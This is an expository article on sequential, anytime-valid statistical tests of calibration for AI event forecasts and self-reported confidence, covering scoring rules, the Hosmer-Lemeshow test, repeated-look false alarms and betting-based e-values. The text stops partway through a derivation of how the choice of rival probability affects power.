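# Sequential Tests of Calibration for AI Forecasts and Self-Reported Confidence

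## Stated probabilities, calibration and the trouble with repeated checks

A forecaster is calibrated when the claims it gives a 70 percent probability come true about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Meteorologists were checking rain forecasts this way by 1920, and medical statisticians check models of patient risk in much the same way today. AI systems now state probabilities too, and we can check those against outcomes in the same way. But the record of forecasts and outcomes keeps growing, and people who find no evidence of miscalibration one week check again the next. Sequential tests are designed to stay valid under these repeated checks, which make the standard statistical tests of calibration unreliable.

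Calibration tests use stated probabilities. A stated probability is a number p between 0 and 1 that a system gives for a yes/no claim before the outcome is known. Some stated probabilities are event forecasts, about what will happen in the world by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes ForecastBench, a running benchmark that puts such questions to AI systems. One question in its round of September 28, 2025 was whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report 10,000 or more H5 avian influenza cases before January 1, 2026. An answer of 0.02 is an event forecast. The outcome is 1 if the agency reports that many cases and 0 if it does not. Resolution is the act of determining the outcome under the question's written criteria.

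The other kind is self-reported confidence, a stated probability that the system's own answer is correct. Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened, and the system answers 1869 with a confidence of 0.9. The answer is correct, so the outcome is 1.

A single outcome is usually weak evidence about whether a forecaster is calibrated. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes an explanation that the UK Met Office used to give on its website: a dry day does not make an 80 percent forecast of rain wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80 percent of them. Even when a forecaster is calibrated, claims given a probability of 0.8 fail about one time in five. A hundred such claims provide much stronger evidence. If the claims are independent, a calibrated forecaster expects 80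 of them to come true, with a standard deviation of 4, and the chance of 65 or fewer is well below one in a thousand. One outcome can refute a stated probability outright only if that probability is 0 or 1.

### Diagrams and scores

Forecasters rarely state the same probability a hundred times. They might say 0.78 for one claim and 0.83 for another, so the usual practice is to sort claims into bins by stated probability and compare the number that came true in each bin with the expected number, which is the sum of the probabilities stated there. The following invented record has 1,000 claims in ten bins.

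| Stated probability | Claims | Expected to come true | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 100 | 35 | 38 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 44 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 56 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 65 | 63 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 85 | 79 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 95 | 88 |

A reliability diagram plots such a table. Each bin becomes a point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its claims that came true on the vertical axis. If the two agree perfectly, every point lies on the diagonal. In the invented record, the lowest bin lies above the diagonal (0.05 stated, 0.09 observed) and the highest lies below it (0.95 stated, 0.88 observed), so the points follow a flatter line. This shape is typical of overconfidence, in which the stated probabilities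 are more extreme than the outcomes warrant.

It is hard to judge by eye how much of a forecaster's apparent miscalibration is due to chance. Hallenbeck's 1920 table of rain forecasts, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, groups 123 forecasts into ten bins. In the bin from 40 to 49 percent, it rained on 8 of 15 occasions. A calibrated forecaster would expect about 7, give or take 2, so chance could explain the difference, even though the observed rate of 53 percent looks like a clear miss on the diagram.

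Forecasts can also be scored one claim at a time, without bins. Two scores are common. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the claim comes true and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −log p if the claim comes true and −log(1 − p) if it does not. (Brier's own version summed over both possible outcomes, so it was twice as large.) Lower is better for both. Statisticians call these scoring rules strictly proper because a forecaster minimises the expected score only by stating the true probability. The two scores differ most when p is close to 0 or 1. The Brier score of a single claim cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite if a claim given a probability of 0 comes true.

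A good score is not evidence of calibration. Suppose that half of a large set of claims are true. System A assigns every claim a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its Brier score is 0.25. System B assigns 0.9 to half of the claims, of which 80 percent are true, and 0.1 to the other half, of which 20 percent are true. System B is overconfident, but it has a better Brier score of 0.17. It also has a better average logarithmic score, 0.54 compared with 0.69 for System A, using natural logarithms.

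Each score is the sum of two losses, a decomposition that Silva Filho and colleagues give in general form. The calibration loss measures the distance between the stated probabilities and the corresponding frequencies. The refinement loss is high when true and false claims receive the same probability. For B's Brier score, the calibration loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the refinement loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For A, they are 0 and 0.25. B scores better because its probabilities are informative, and its miscalibration adds only 0.01 to its total of 0.17.

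Whether that miscalibration matters depends on how people use the probability. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, gives a medical example. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk crosses a threshold, so a model that predicts 8 percent when the true risk is 5 percent can lead them to treat the wrong patients, however well it ranks patients by risk.

### A test for one look

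Statisticians test whether a system is calibrated by starting with the null hypothesis that it is. They then measure how far the record disagrees with that hypothesis, using a measure whose behaviour they know when the hypothesis is true. If the disagreement is too large to be explained by chance, they reject the hypothesis.

The best-known test of this kind for yes/no outcomes is the one that Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed in 1980, and it works directly on a table like the one above. Write O for the number of claims in a bin that came true and E for the number expected to, and write O′ and E′ for the corresponding numbers of claims that turned out false. The statistic is the sum, over all bins, of

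(O − E)² / E + (O′ − E′)² / E′.

In the top bin of the invented record this is (88 − 95)²/95 + (12 − 5)²/5, or about 10.3. The nine other bins together add 9.6, for a total of about 19.96. Under the null hypothesis, and with enough claims in each bin, the total follows approximately a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of squares in that sum, its degrees of freedom, equals the number of bins, provided that nobody fitted the probabilities to these same outcomes. (For a model fitted to them the convention is to subtract two.)

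A chi-squared variable with ten degrees of freedom is 19.96 or more about 3 percent of the time. This 0.03 is the p-value, the probability of a disagreement at least as large as the one observed if the system is calibrated. It is not the probability that the system is calibrated, which this kind of calculation cannot give.

An analyst who rejects calibration whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less accepts a false alarm rate, written α (alpha), of 5 percent, so she will wrongly reject one calibrated system in twenty. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test stays fairly close to this rate when she uses it once. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 sets of calibrated predictions at each of four sample sizes between 1,024 and 8,192, and the ten-bin test rejected 4.5 to 6.2 percent of them.

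A test's quality also depends on its power, the probability that it detects a given miscalibration with a given number of outcomes. A test can have high power against one fault and very little against another. Ebrahim proposes a test, related to the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, for detecting smooth distortions of the calibration curve. In simulations with 2,000 patients, it detected an overfitted model, whose predictions were too spread out, in 99 percent of runs. When the calibration curve crossed the diagonal twice, it rejected calibration in only 37 of 500 data sets of 1,000 records each, not much above its false alarm rate, while a test that smooths over neighbouring records did so in 496 of the same 500. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence of calibration unless it is known which faults the test could have detected.

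What the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can detect depends heavily on the bins, which the analyst chooses. For the invented record used earlier, ten bins give p = 0.03, and merging neighbouring bins to make five gives p = 0.012. With two bins, one on each side of 0.5, p is 0.068 and the system passes. With a single bin, the surplus of true claims at the low end and the shortfall at the high end nearly cancel (493 true claims against 500 expected), so the test misses the miscalibration.

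The choice of bins also affects the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on real data. Henzi and colleagues used 2005 records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. They fitted a model of default on one part of the data, corrected its probabilities on a second part, and tested the corrected probabilities on the remaining 6,000 customers. They ran the test with five ways of drawing the bins and every number of bins from 5 to 20, for a total of 80 tests of the same prediction method. The p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91, and 24 were below 0.05. Fixing the number of bins does not solve the problem. With twelve bins, the five procedures gave p-values of 0.00, 0.02, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.91.

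Many customers shared exactly the same predicted probability, and two of the five procedures split these ties by outcome, which can create disagreement where there was none. A data file that happens to arrive in a convenient order can do the same without anyone noticing. Even without those two procedures, the p-values still span the whole range from 0.00 to 0.91. Gross miscalibration shows up with any choice of bins, and all 80 tests rejected the model's uncorrected probabilities. But in doubtful cases, where a test is most needed, the result depends on the bins. Ebrahim found the same on about 35,000 hospital patients, where the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected the fitted model with ten groups (p = 0.041) but not with any finer division he tried.

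### Looking more than once

An analyst can prevent abuse of bins by fixing them before she sees any outcomes. Repeated checks are harder to deal with. The 5 percent false alarm rate applies only when she collects a set number of outcomes, computes the p-value once, and stops. Suppose she instead computes it after every new batch and announces miscalibration the first time it drops below 0.05. Each check then adds another chance of rejecting a calibrated system through bad luck, and later outcomes can't reverse the rejection.

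*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in K independent looks, each at level α, as 1 − (1 − α)^K. For ten looks at the 5 percent level, that is about 40 percent. If all ten looks used identical data, the rate would stay at 5 percent. The rate for repeated looks at a growing record lies in between, because each look includes the data from earlier ones. Ebrahim simulated this for a calibration test on patients who arrive over time. A single look had a false alarm rate close to 5 percent, whether it came after 10,000 patients or after 100,000. Looking ten times and rejecting at the first significant result raised the rate to 21 percent.

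Medical statisticians have known this for half a century. Peter Armitage, who worked on sequential plans for clinical trials from the 1950s, explains in the James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* that the usual formulas for error probabilities are valid for single analyses but not for continuous ones. In 1974 Klim McPherson put the false positive rate for ten unadjusted looks at nearly 20 percent, according to the same library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. His figure for trials is close to Ebrahim's for calibration because repeated checks raise the false positive rate in the same way whatever the data are about.

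The false positive rate keeps rising after ten looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated surveys in which respondents chose between two profiles at random, so there was no effect to find. Under continuous monitoring, an ordinary test had declared an effect in about 35 percent of the surveys by a sample size of 2,500, and a joint test of several effects had done so in about 38 percent. If monitoring continues indefinitely, the rate rises to 100 percent. The gap between observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations, keeps fluctuating as outcomes accumulate, and by the law of the iterated logarithm it eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

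The classical remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07 percent per look brings the overall false alarm rate for ten looks back to 5 percent. Ebrahim used the cruder method of dividing 5 percent by ten, and his false alarm rate fell to 3.0 percent, which was lower than necessary and reduced the test's power somewhat. Both methods require the analyst to set the number of looks in advance, and McPherson insisted that a trial's protocol should also fix their timing.

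The number of checks is hard to fix in advance for AI systems. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes in questions and resolutions every night, and the Forecasting Research Institute updates the public leaderboard on the same schedule. The leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy and does not test calibration. But anyone who runs a calibration test on the published record can rerun it each morning, and someone who gets a p-value of 0.07 has good reason to try again the next day. Dividing a 5 percent significance level equally among a year of nightly checks leaves a threshold of about 0.00014 per check, which is far too strict given that the record hardly changes from one night to the next. The choice of a year is also arbitrary, because nobody knows when readers will stop checking, and several may be checking at once on different schedules.

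A sequential test does not need the timetable. It keeps the false alarm rate at or below α however often anyone looks and whenever they stop, even if they stop because they like the result. Statisticians call this property anytime-valid. The analyst keeps a running measure of evidence instead of computing a new p-value at each look. This measure is in effect the capital of someone who bets against the stated probabilities, and the analyst rejects calibration if it ever reaches a threshold fixed at the start (20 for a false alarm rate of 5 percent). *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) builds calibration tests of this kind for economic forecasts. In the simulated surveys of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent with the anytime-valid procedure but exceeded 35 percent with the ordinary test over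 the same monitoring period. An analyst with an inconclusive record may therefore wait for more outcomes and continue testing without adjusting for earlier looks.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, and providing it reduces the test's power. Henzi and colleagues built a one-look calibration test from the same components. At a nominal 5 percent level, it rejected at most 1 percent of their calibrated data sets, and it detected miscalibration less often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. They attribute the loss of power to two causes. The test must use part of the data to estimate which way the probabilities are off, and that estimate is inexact.

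## What exactly a calibration test can reject

A calibration test can reject only the hypothesis it takes as its null, and "calibrated" can refer to several different hypotheses. For a claim with stated probability p, the outcome Y is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 otherwise. E(Y | p) is then the expected frequency with which claims given probability p come true. Where the order of the record matters, a subscript t marks the t-th claim.

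- (a) E(Y) = E(p). The average stated probability equals the overall frequency.
- (b) E(Y | p) = p. The frequency matches at each stated value.
- (c) E(Yₜ | p₁, …, pₜ, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) = pₜ. The match holds whatever the earlier forecasts and outcomes were.
- (d) E(Yₜ | Iₜ) = pₜ, where Iₜ is the information available just before the outcome. It contains everything that (c) conditions on and may contain much more, such as the subject of the question.
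- (e) E(Y | p) = g(p) in every long stretch of the record, with the same function g throughout. The relation between probabilities and outcomes does not change, whether or not it is right.

The expectation in (a), (b) and (e) is over claims picked at random from the record or from a stretch of it. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) calls (a) unconditional calibration, (b) auto-calibration and (d) conditional calibration.

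The first four claims are ordered from weakest, (a), to strongest, (d), so a forecaster who satisfies one also satisfies those before it. An analyst who rejects (a) has therefore also rejected (b), (c) and (d), but one who rejects (c) does not yet know whether (a) and (b) hold.

### Averages, stated values and the past

System B from the previous section satisfies (a) and fails (b). Its average stated probability and the overall frequency of true claims are both 0.5, but its claims at 0.9 came true 80 percent of the time and those at 0.1 came true 20 percent. Economists usually test (b) by fitting a straight line to outcomes against forecasts and checking that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. For System B the intercept is 0.125 and the slope is 0.75.

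*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) separates (b) from (c) with an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between forecasts of 100 percent and 0 percent and is always right. Another forecasts 50 percent every day. It rains on half of those days, so he also satisfies (b), and his reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. The fraction of rainy days is exactly one half after an even number of days and differs from one half by 1/(2t) after an odd number t.

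Given the past record, though, the chance of rain tomorrow is either 0 or 1, so the second forecaster fails (c). A bettor can exploit this because saying 50 percent amounts to offering even odds. If she puts 99 percent of her capital each day on the weather that the pattern predicts and 1 percent on the opposite, she multiplies her capital by 1.98 a day. Starting from 1, she has 15.4 after four days and 30.4 after five, which is past the threshold of 20 for rejection at the 5 percent level. She can't make money against the first forecaster.

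Most sequential tests take (c) as their null hypothesis, because the analyst already has the past record when the next claim arrives. Henzi and colleagues point out that this makes the sequential case easier to treat than the classical one, since the claims need not be independent of each other. If they are independent, the past carries no information about the next outcome, and (c) reduces to (b). If they are not, a test of (c) may well reject a forecaster whose reliability diagram is flawless. Such a rejection is correct, but it is easy to misread as evidence of bias. The man who says 50 percent every day has no bias in either direction, but the test can reject him because he ignores an obvious pattern.

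Real patterns are weaker than strict alternation. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) simulated yes/no outcomes that had the right overall frequency but depended on the outcome just before. A sequential test that bet only on the overall frequency typically reached the end of 1,460 rounds without rejecting, or rejected near the end. A test that also used the preceding outcome was equally valid and rejected quickly over much of the range of settings they tried.

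### Errors that cancel across subjects

Suppose a system answers questions on history and chemistry, with the subject of each question decided by a coin toss, and reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. It gets 50 percent of the history questions and 90 percent of the chemistry questions right. Overall, 70 percent of its answers are right, so (a) and (b) hold. (c) also holds, because earlier answers don't help predict the next subject. But (d) fails if the information includes the subject. If 0.7 were the right confidence for each subject, the analyst would expect 70 correct answers in a hundred questions on each, with a standard deviation of 4.6, but would see about 50 and 90. The system would therefore fail badly when the subjects are tested separately, even though it passes on the pooled data.

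More outcomes do not help a pooled test here. Antonov and colleagues prove more generally that if a forecaster is calibrated relative to the information a test uses, the test rejects with probability at most α, however long it runs and however wrong the forecaster is relative to richer information.

The pooled pass also depends on the order and mix of subjects. If the subjects alternated instead of coming at random, they could be inferred from the past record, and (c) would fail too. If 80 percent of the questions came from history, the answers given at 0.7 would be right only 58 percent of the time, even though the system had not changed.

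AI systems make errors of this kind. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 88 percent confident on average across its question sets. They tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning problems from the law school admission test and on a task of spotting hallucinated text, and underconfident on science questions and the English part of the SAT. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a family of models for European languages, computed the calibration error separately for each source of questions. The average was 0.035, more than twice the pooled figure, because pooling lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. At all three sizes, the models were overconfident on a multilingual knowledge test and a Norwegian quiz and underconfident on grammar.

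Splitting the data can also mislead. The error in *Zuse* reached 0.067 when the data were split by language, but the paper attributes this largely to the mix of tasks in each language. An analyst who had split only by language would have found real miscalibration and wrongly attributed it mainly to language.

The right correction also depends on the split. A common one divides a model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. For the 27-billion-parameter model, using a single temperature for all sources reduced the error on 7 of the 11. Temperatures fitted separately to each source would have ranged from about 0.25, which makes probabilities more extreme, to 2.5, which makes them less extreme.

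Antonov and colleagues found a similar gap in sales forecasts. They tested Chronos-2, an AI forecasting model, on 1,115 shops of the Rossmann chain. Each forecast gave a sales figure and the probability that actual sales would not exceed it, so it could be treated as a yes/no forecast. For probabilities in the middle of the range, tests that used no information about the day rarely rejected calibration. Tests that took account of whether the shop was running a promotion, or whether it was a Saturday, rejected it far more often. Using every available feature was not always best, because the test then has to learn which features matter.

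Nobody can test (d) in full, because the information has no natural limit and could include what a rival forecaster says. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, distinguish a forecaster who makes the best use of her own information from one who also makes the best use of her competitors'. A careful forecaster can fail the second, stricter standard just because somebody else knows more.

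Checking calibration separately for every combination of two forecasters' probabilities takes a very large number of outcomes. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an older test that sorts each forecaster's probabilities into five ranges and requires the observed frequency to be right in all 25 combinations. A forecaster who always named the range containing the true probability passed in only 11 percent of runs with 10,000 outcomes and in 85 percent of runs with a million.

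Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, propose a more practical test for medical risk models. They use part of the data to train models that predict where the errors lie, and the rest to test those predictions. This avoids checking every subgroup of patients, which become more numerous and smaller with each added variable. On a model of mortality risk, the method more than doubled the power of existing ones. But it can find only the groups that the recorded variables describe. An analyst can refute (d) with one well-chosen piece of information but can never confirm it.

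### Stability

Claim (e), stability, is weaker than (c) and (d). Any forecaster who satisfies either of those is stable, with g(p) = p, but a badly calibrated forecaster can be stable too. For the place where it rains every other day, Foster and Hart also consider a forecaster who says 75 percent on wet days and 25 percent on dry ones. Both numbers are wrong in the same way every time, so anyone who knows this can read 75 percent as certain rain and 25 percent as no rain, and has a perfect forecast.

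A forecaster can also satisfy (b) over a whole record without her calibration being stable. Suppose claims given a probability of 0.7 come true 60 percent of the time in the first half of a year and 80 percent in the second, so that the frequency over the full year is 70 percent. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe the dilemma this creates for a weather forecaster using an ordinary test. If she waits until the end of the year as planned, the biases may have cancelled out, but if she tests at midyear because the forecasts look bad, her p-value is no longer valid.

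The same problem occurs in economic forecasting. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, some models failed mainly during particular episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed these failures.

A sequential test of (c) can reject in such an episode. The analyst can't tell from the rejection alone whether the forecaster was always biased or has recently changed, so stability monitors use (e) as their null hypothesis instead.

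### Numerical forecasts

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's inflation, rather than a yes/no claim. The forecaster then states a whole distribution, so calibration needs a new definition. The usual one relies on the probability integral transform, Z = F(Y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and Y is the outcome, now a quantity rather than 0 or 1. If the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2, and the actual temperature is 22, then Z is 0.84, because the forecast put 84 percent of its probability at or below 22.

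If the forecast distribution is correct, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10th percentile 10 percent of the time, below its 20th percentile 20 percent of the time, and so on, so Z is uniform between 0 and 1. A histogram of many Z values should then be flat. If it isn't, its shape suggests what is wrong. Biased forecasts pile the values up at one end. Forecasts that are too narrow, the numerical form of overconfidence, produce a U shape because too many outcomes land in the tails. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

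Counts need one adjustment, since F jumps at whole numbers. Write F(Y−) for the probability that the forecast gives to values strictly below the outcome, and let V be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then

Z = F(Y−) + V × (F(Y) − F(Y−)).

Suppose a forecast gives a probability of 0.6 to no hurricanes this season. If none occurs, Z is drawn at random between 0 and 0.6.

Arnold and colleagues' sequential version requires each Z to be uniform given the earlier ones. For forecasts one step ahead, this means the Z values are independent as well as uniform. The requirement resembles (c) but is weaker, because it conditions on earlier values of Z and not on the forecasts and outcomes themselves.

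One of their examples shows the difference. Each day's value is normally distributed around the previous day's, with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster knows this, but each day she tosses a coin and averages the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1. Her forecast is therefore off-centre by half a standard deviation every day. The upward and downward errors offset each other, making Z exactly uniform, so a test based on Z alone has no power against her. But anyone who compares her forecast with the previous day's value can tell which way it is wrong.

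### Exact calibration or a margin

All of these claims are equalities, and hardly anyone believes that a real forecaster satisfies them exactly. It would be a coincidence if statements given a probability of 0.7 had a true frequency of exactly 0.7 rather than 0.69 or 0.712. This is even less likely for AI systems, because they favour round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4 percent of the confidence reports from chat models without a reasoning mode were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for reasoning models.

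With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose claims given 0.7 confidence are true with probability 0.71. With 100 such claims, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4.6 percentage points, so the one-point gap is too small to detect reliably. With 100,000 claims, the standard error is about 0.15 points, and the same gap is nearly seven standard errors. A sequential test has no planned end, so if it has any power against small gaps, it will eventually reject almost every real system. The useful information is how soon it rejects and how large the gap is.

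*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this from a large data set on low birth weight. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test clearly rejected the paper's model, even though the plausible range for its calibration curve included the diagonal everywhere and was narrow at the small probabilities that mattered most.

Exact tests can also reject the better forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two models that forecast the next day's variance of US stock index futures between 2008 and the start of 2022. The model that used intraday trading data had the better average score, 1.775 compared with 2.522 (lower is better). It failed the calibration test with a p-value of 0.001, while the weaker model passed with 0.991, so a regulator using only this test would have rejected the more useful model. Miscalibration added only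 0.034 to that model's score.

There are still good reasons to test the exact claim. The test needs no margin, and a margin chosen after the fact can let almost any record pass. Users also act on the stated probability, not on a range around it. And the exact test is not oversensitive on a short record. With 500 claims at 0.7, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a rejection usually points to a gap worth knowing about.

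The alternative is to build a tolerance δ (delta) into the null hypothesis. In place of (b), it becomes

|E(Y | p) − p| ≤ δ,

and (c) and (d) change in the same way. Feng and colleagues implement this for frequencies that are too high by testing p + δ, capped at 1, instead of p. If the false alarm rate is correct for a forecaster who sits exactly at the edge of the margin, it is no higher for anyone inside it. The test then needs more outcomes to detect a forecaster who lies only a little outside.

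A margin makes comparisons between systems fairer. If the null hypothesis is exact calibration, a system with a gap of one point and 100,000 outcomes will fail, while a system with a gap of five points and 200 outcomes will usually pass. But the same margin does not suit every probability. A δ of 0.03 is harmless around 0.7 for most purposes. Around 0.02, it allows any true frequency up to 0.05, which is two and a half times the stated risk. At 0.08, the overstated risk in Ebrahim's medical example would fall within the margin. Analysts who care about rare events need a narrower margin at low probabilities, or one expressed as a ratio.

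If people will monitor a system for years, the argument for a margin seems stronger, as long as they set the margin before the first outcome arrives. For a few hundred outcomes, the exact test is simpler and loses little if they report the estimated gap with it.

Two other designs fall between these. *T-Cal* (2022) keeps exact calibration as the null hypothesis but judges a test only by its power against forecasters who are miscalibrated by at least a set amount. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) uses two thresholds for distance from calibration. The test should accept forecasters below the lower threshold and reject those above the higher one, and it may do either in between.

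A margin also lets the analyst make miscalibration the null hypothesis. Dimitriadis and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the true frequency differs from p by more than a small ε. Rejecting it is evidence of adequate calibration, which no test of exact calibration can provide. Their method assumes that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and its bounds are too wide to be useful with fewer than 5,000 observations.

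## How a sequential test works: betting against the stated probabilities

If a system gives a claim a probability of 0.9, then 0.9 is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim comes true and nothing otherwise. Buyers and sellers at that price both break even on average if the probability is right, but one side makes money on average if it is wrong. A sequential test of calibration measures the evidence against a forecaster by the capital of an imaginary bettor, who starts with 1 and trades against the stated probabilities, reinvesting whatever she has.

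### A single bet

Before the outcome is known, the bettor chooses a probability q to rival the system's stated probability p. She multiplies her capital by q/p if the claim is true and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is false. Suppose the system states 0.9 and she chooses 0.8, betting that it is overconfident. If the claim is true, her capital falls by about 11% (0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889). If it is false, her capital doubles (0.2/0.1 = 2).

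If p is correct, the claim comes true with probability p, and the expected factor is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Because q drops out, no choice of rival probability gives the bettor an edge when p is correct. Her factor is an e-value, which is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Henzi and colleagues point out that essentially every e-value for a single yes/no claim has this form for some q, so an analyst loses nothing by using it.

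If p is wrong, the expected factor exceeds 1 exactly when q lies on the same side of p as the true probability. With p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and a true probability of 0.85, it is 0.85 × 0.889 + 0.15 × 2, or about 1.056. The bettor does not have to be right about the size of the error to have a favourable bet, only about its direction. (Whether a favourable bet also makes her capital grow in the long run is a separate matter.)

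The same factor can take the form of a trade in tickets. With Y equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, it equals

1 + L(p − Y), where L = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)).

Here L is the number of tickets that the bettor sells per unit of capital. She receives p for each and pays out 1 if the claim comes true. In the example L is 1.11, so she collects 1.00 and, if the answer is right, pays out 1.11, which leaves her with 0.889. A negative L means that she buys tickets because she thinks p is too low. L must stay between −1/p and 1/(1 − p), or she could end up in debt. For p = 0.9 that is a range from −1.11 to 10. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, a contrary outcome makes her capital infinite.)

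### From one bet to a running test

The bettor's capital after n claims is the product of her n factors. She may choose each q using all earlier outcomes and all the probabilities stated so far, including the current one, but not the outcome she is betting on. Under null hypothesis (c), in which each stated probability is right given the earlier forecasts and outcomes, every factor has an expected value of 1 given the past. Her expected capital after the next claim therefore equals her current capital, which makes her capital a martingale. Her expected capital after any fixed number of claims, averaged over all possible records, is 1.

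The bettor can also use information beyond the record, in which case the null hypothesis becomes (d). The system from the previous section reports 0.7 on every question but gets 50 percent of history questions and 90 percent of chemistry questions right. A bettor who uses q = 0.5 for history and q = 0.9 for chemistry typically reaches a capital of 20 in about 30 questions.

The logarithm of her capital compares two logarithmic scores, for which lower is better. Taking the logarithm of each factor and adding up gives

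log capital = (total logarithmic score of the stated probabilities) − (total logarithmic score of the rival probabilities).

A capital of 20 therefore means that the rival probabilities have scored better than the stated ones by a total of log 20, or about 3.0 points. The overconfident System B from the first section, which stated 0.9 and 0.1, had an average logarithmic score of 0.545. A rival who states the true frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.500. The gap of 0.044 per claim adds up to 3.0 after about 68 claims.

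How large must the capital be before the analyst rejects calibration? The answer comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If every bet is fair and the bettor starts with 1, then

P(her capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Let the bettor stop as soon as her capital reaches 1/α, or after n claims if it has not done so by then. Stopping early cannot change her expected capital, because each bet was fair and not betting is fair too, so the expected value of what she finally holds is still 1. She holds at least 1/α if she reached the target and at least 0 if she did not. Hence

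1 ≥ (1/α) × P(she reaches 1/α within n claims),

and the probability is at most α. The bound does not depend on n, so it holds for a record of any length.

The analyst therefore rejects calibration when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5 percent and 100 for 1 percent. She may check the capital after every outcome. If it later falls below the threshold, the rejection stands, because the inequality applies to the highest value the capital reaches. For the same reason, 1 divided by that highest value is a p-value that remains valid at any time. If two teams test a system on independent sets of questions and finish with capitals of 5 and 6, the product of 30 is also a valid e-value. The product would not be valid if the teams had picked those two results from a larger set because they were high.

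### Seventy statements at 90 percent

Suppose a system answers 70 questions and reports a confidence of 0.9 each time, while the bettor uses q = 0.8 throughout. A calibrated system would make about 7 errors. If this one makes 14, her capital is 0.889^56 × 2^14, or about 22, and the analyst rejects calibration at the 5 percent level. If it makes 7, her capital is about 0.08.

Replacing one right answer with a wrong one multiplies the final capital by 2.25, so she would have about 10 with 13 errors and 4.4 with 12. A test that looks only once, after exactly 70 answers, would reject at 12 errors, since a calibrated system makes that many or more only 4.4 percent of the time. The sequential test needs two more errors because it lets her look after every answer.

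In return, the test can end early. If the first five answers are all wrong, the analyst's capital is 32 and she can stop. A calibrated system has one chance in 100,000 of getting all five wrong. With q and p fixed, the final capital depends only on how many answers are right and how many are wrong. Their order still affects whether and when it crosses the threshold along the way, because right answers reduce the capital.

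The actual false alarm rate here is somewhat below 5 percent. The bettor's capital can double from just under 20 to just under 40, so she has between 20 and 40 when she crosses the threshold. If the system is calibrated, her capital shrinks towards 0 in every run that never crosses. Her expected capital must remain 1, so the probability of crossing is between 1/40 and 1/20. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) describes this overshoot past 20 as the main reason Ville's bound is not exact when outcomes come one at a time, and as a minor effect in practice.

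The test can also allow a margin in the null hypothesis. Suppose the analyst will tolerate overconfidence of up to three percentage points. The bettor then bets against a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.9, so a right answer multiplies her capital by 0.8/0.87 and a wrong one by 0.2/0.13. If the true frequency of right answers is 0.87 or higher, her expected factor is at most 1, so the same threshold applies. After 14 errors in 70 answers, she has only 3.8 times her starting capital, and the analyst cannot yet say that the overconfidence exceeds the margin.

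### Why the choice of q matters

The false alarm rate stays below α whatever q the bettor uses. The power of the test depends on it heavily. If a system that always says 0.9 has a true error rate r, a bettor with q = 0.8 increases the logarithm of her capital by an average of

r × log 2 + (1 − r) × log 0.889 = 0.811r − 0.118

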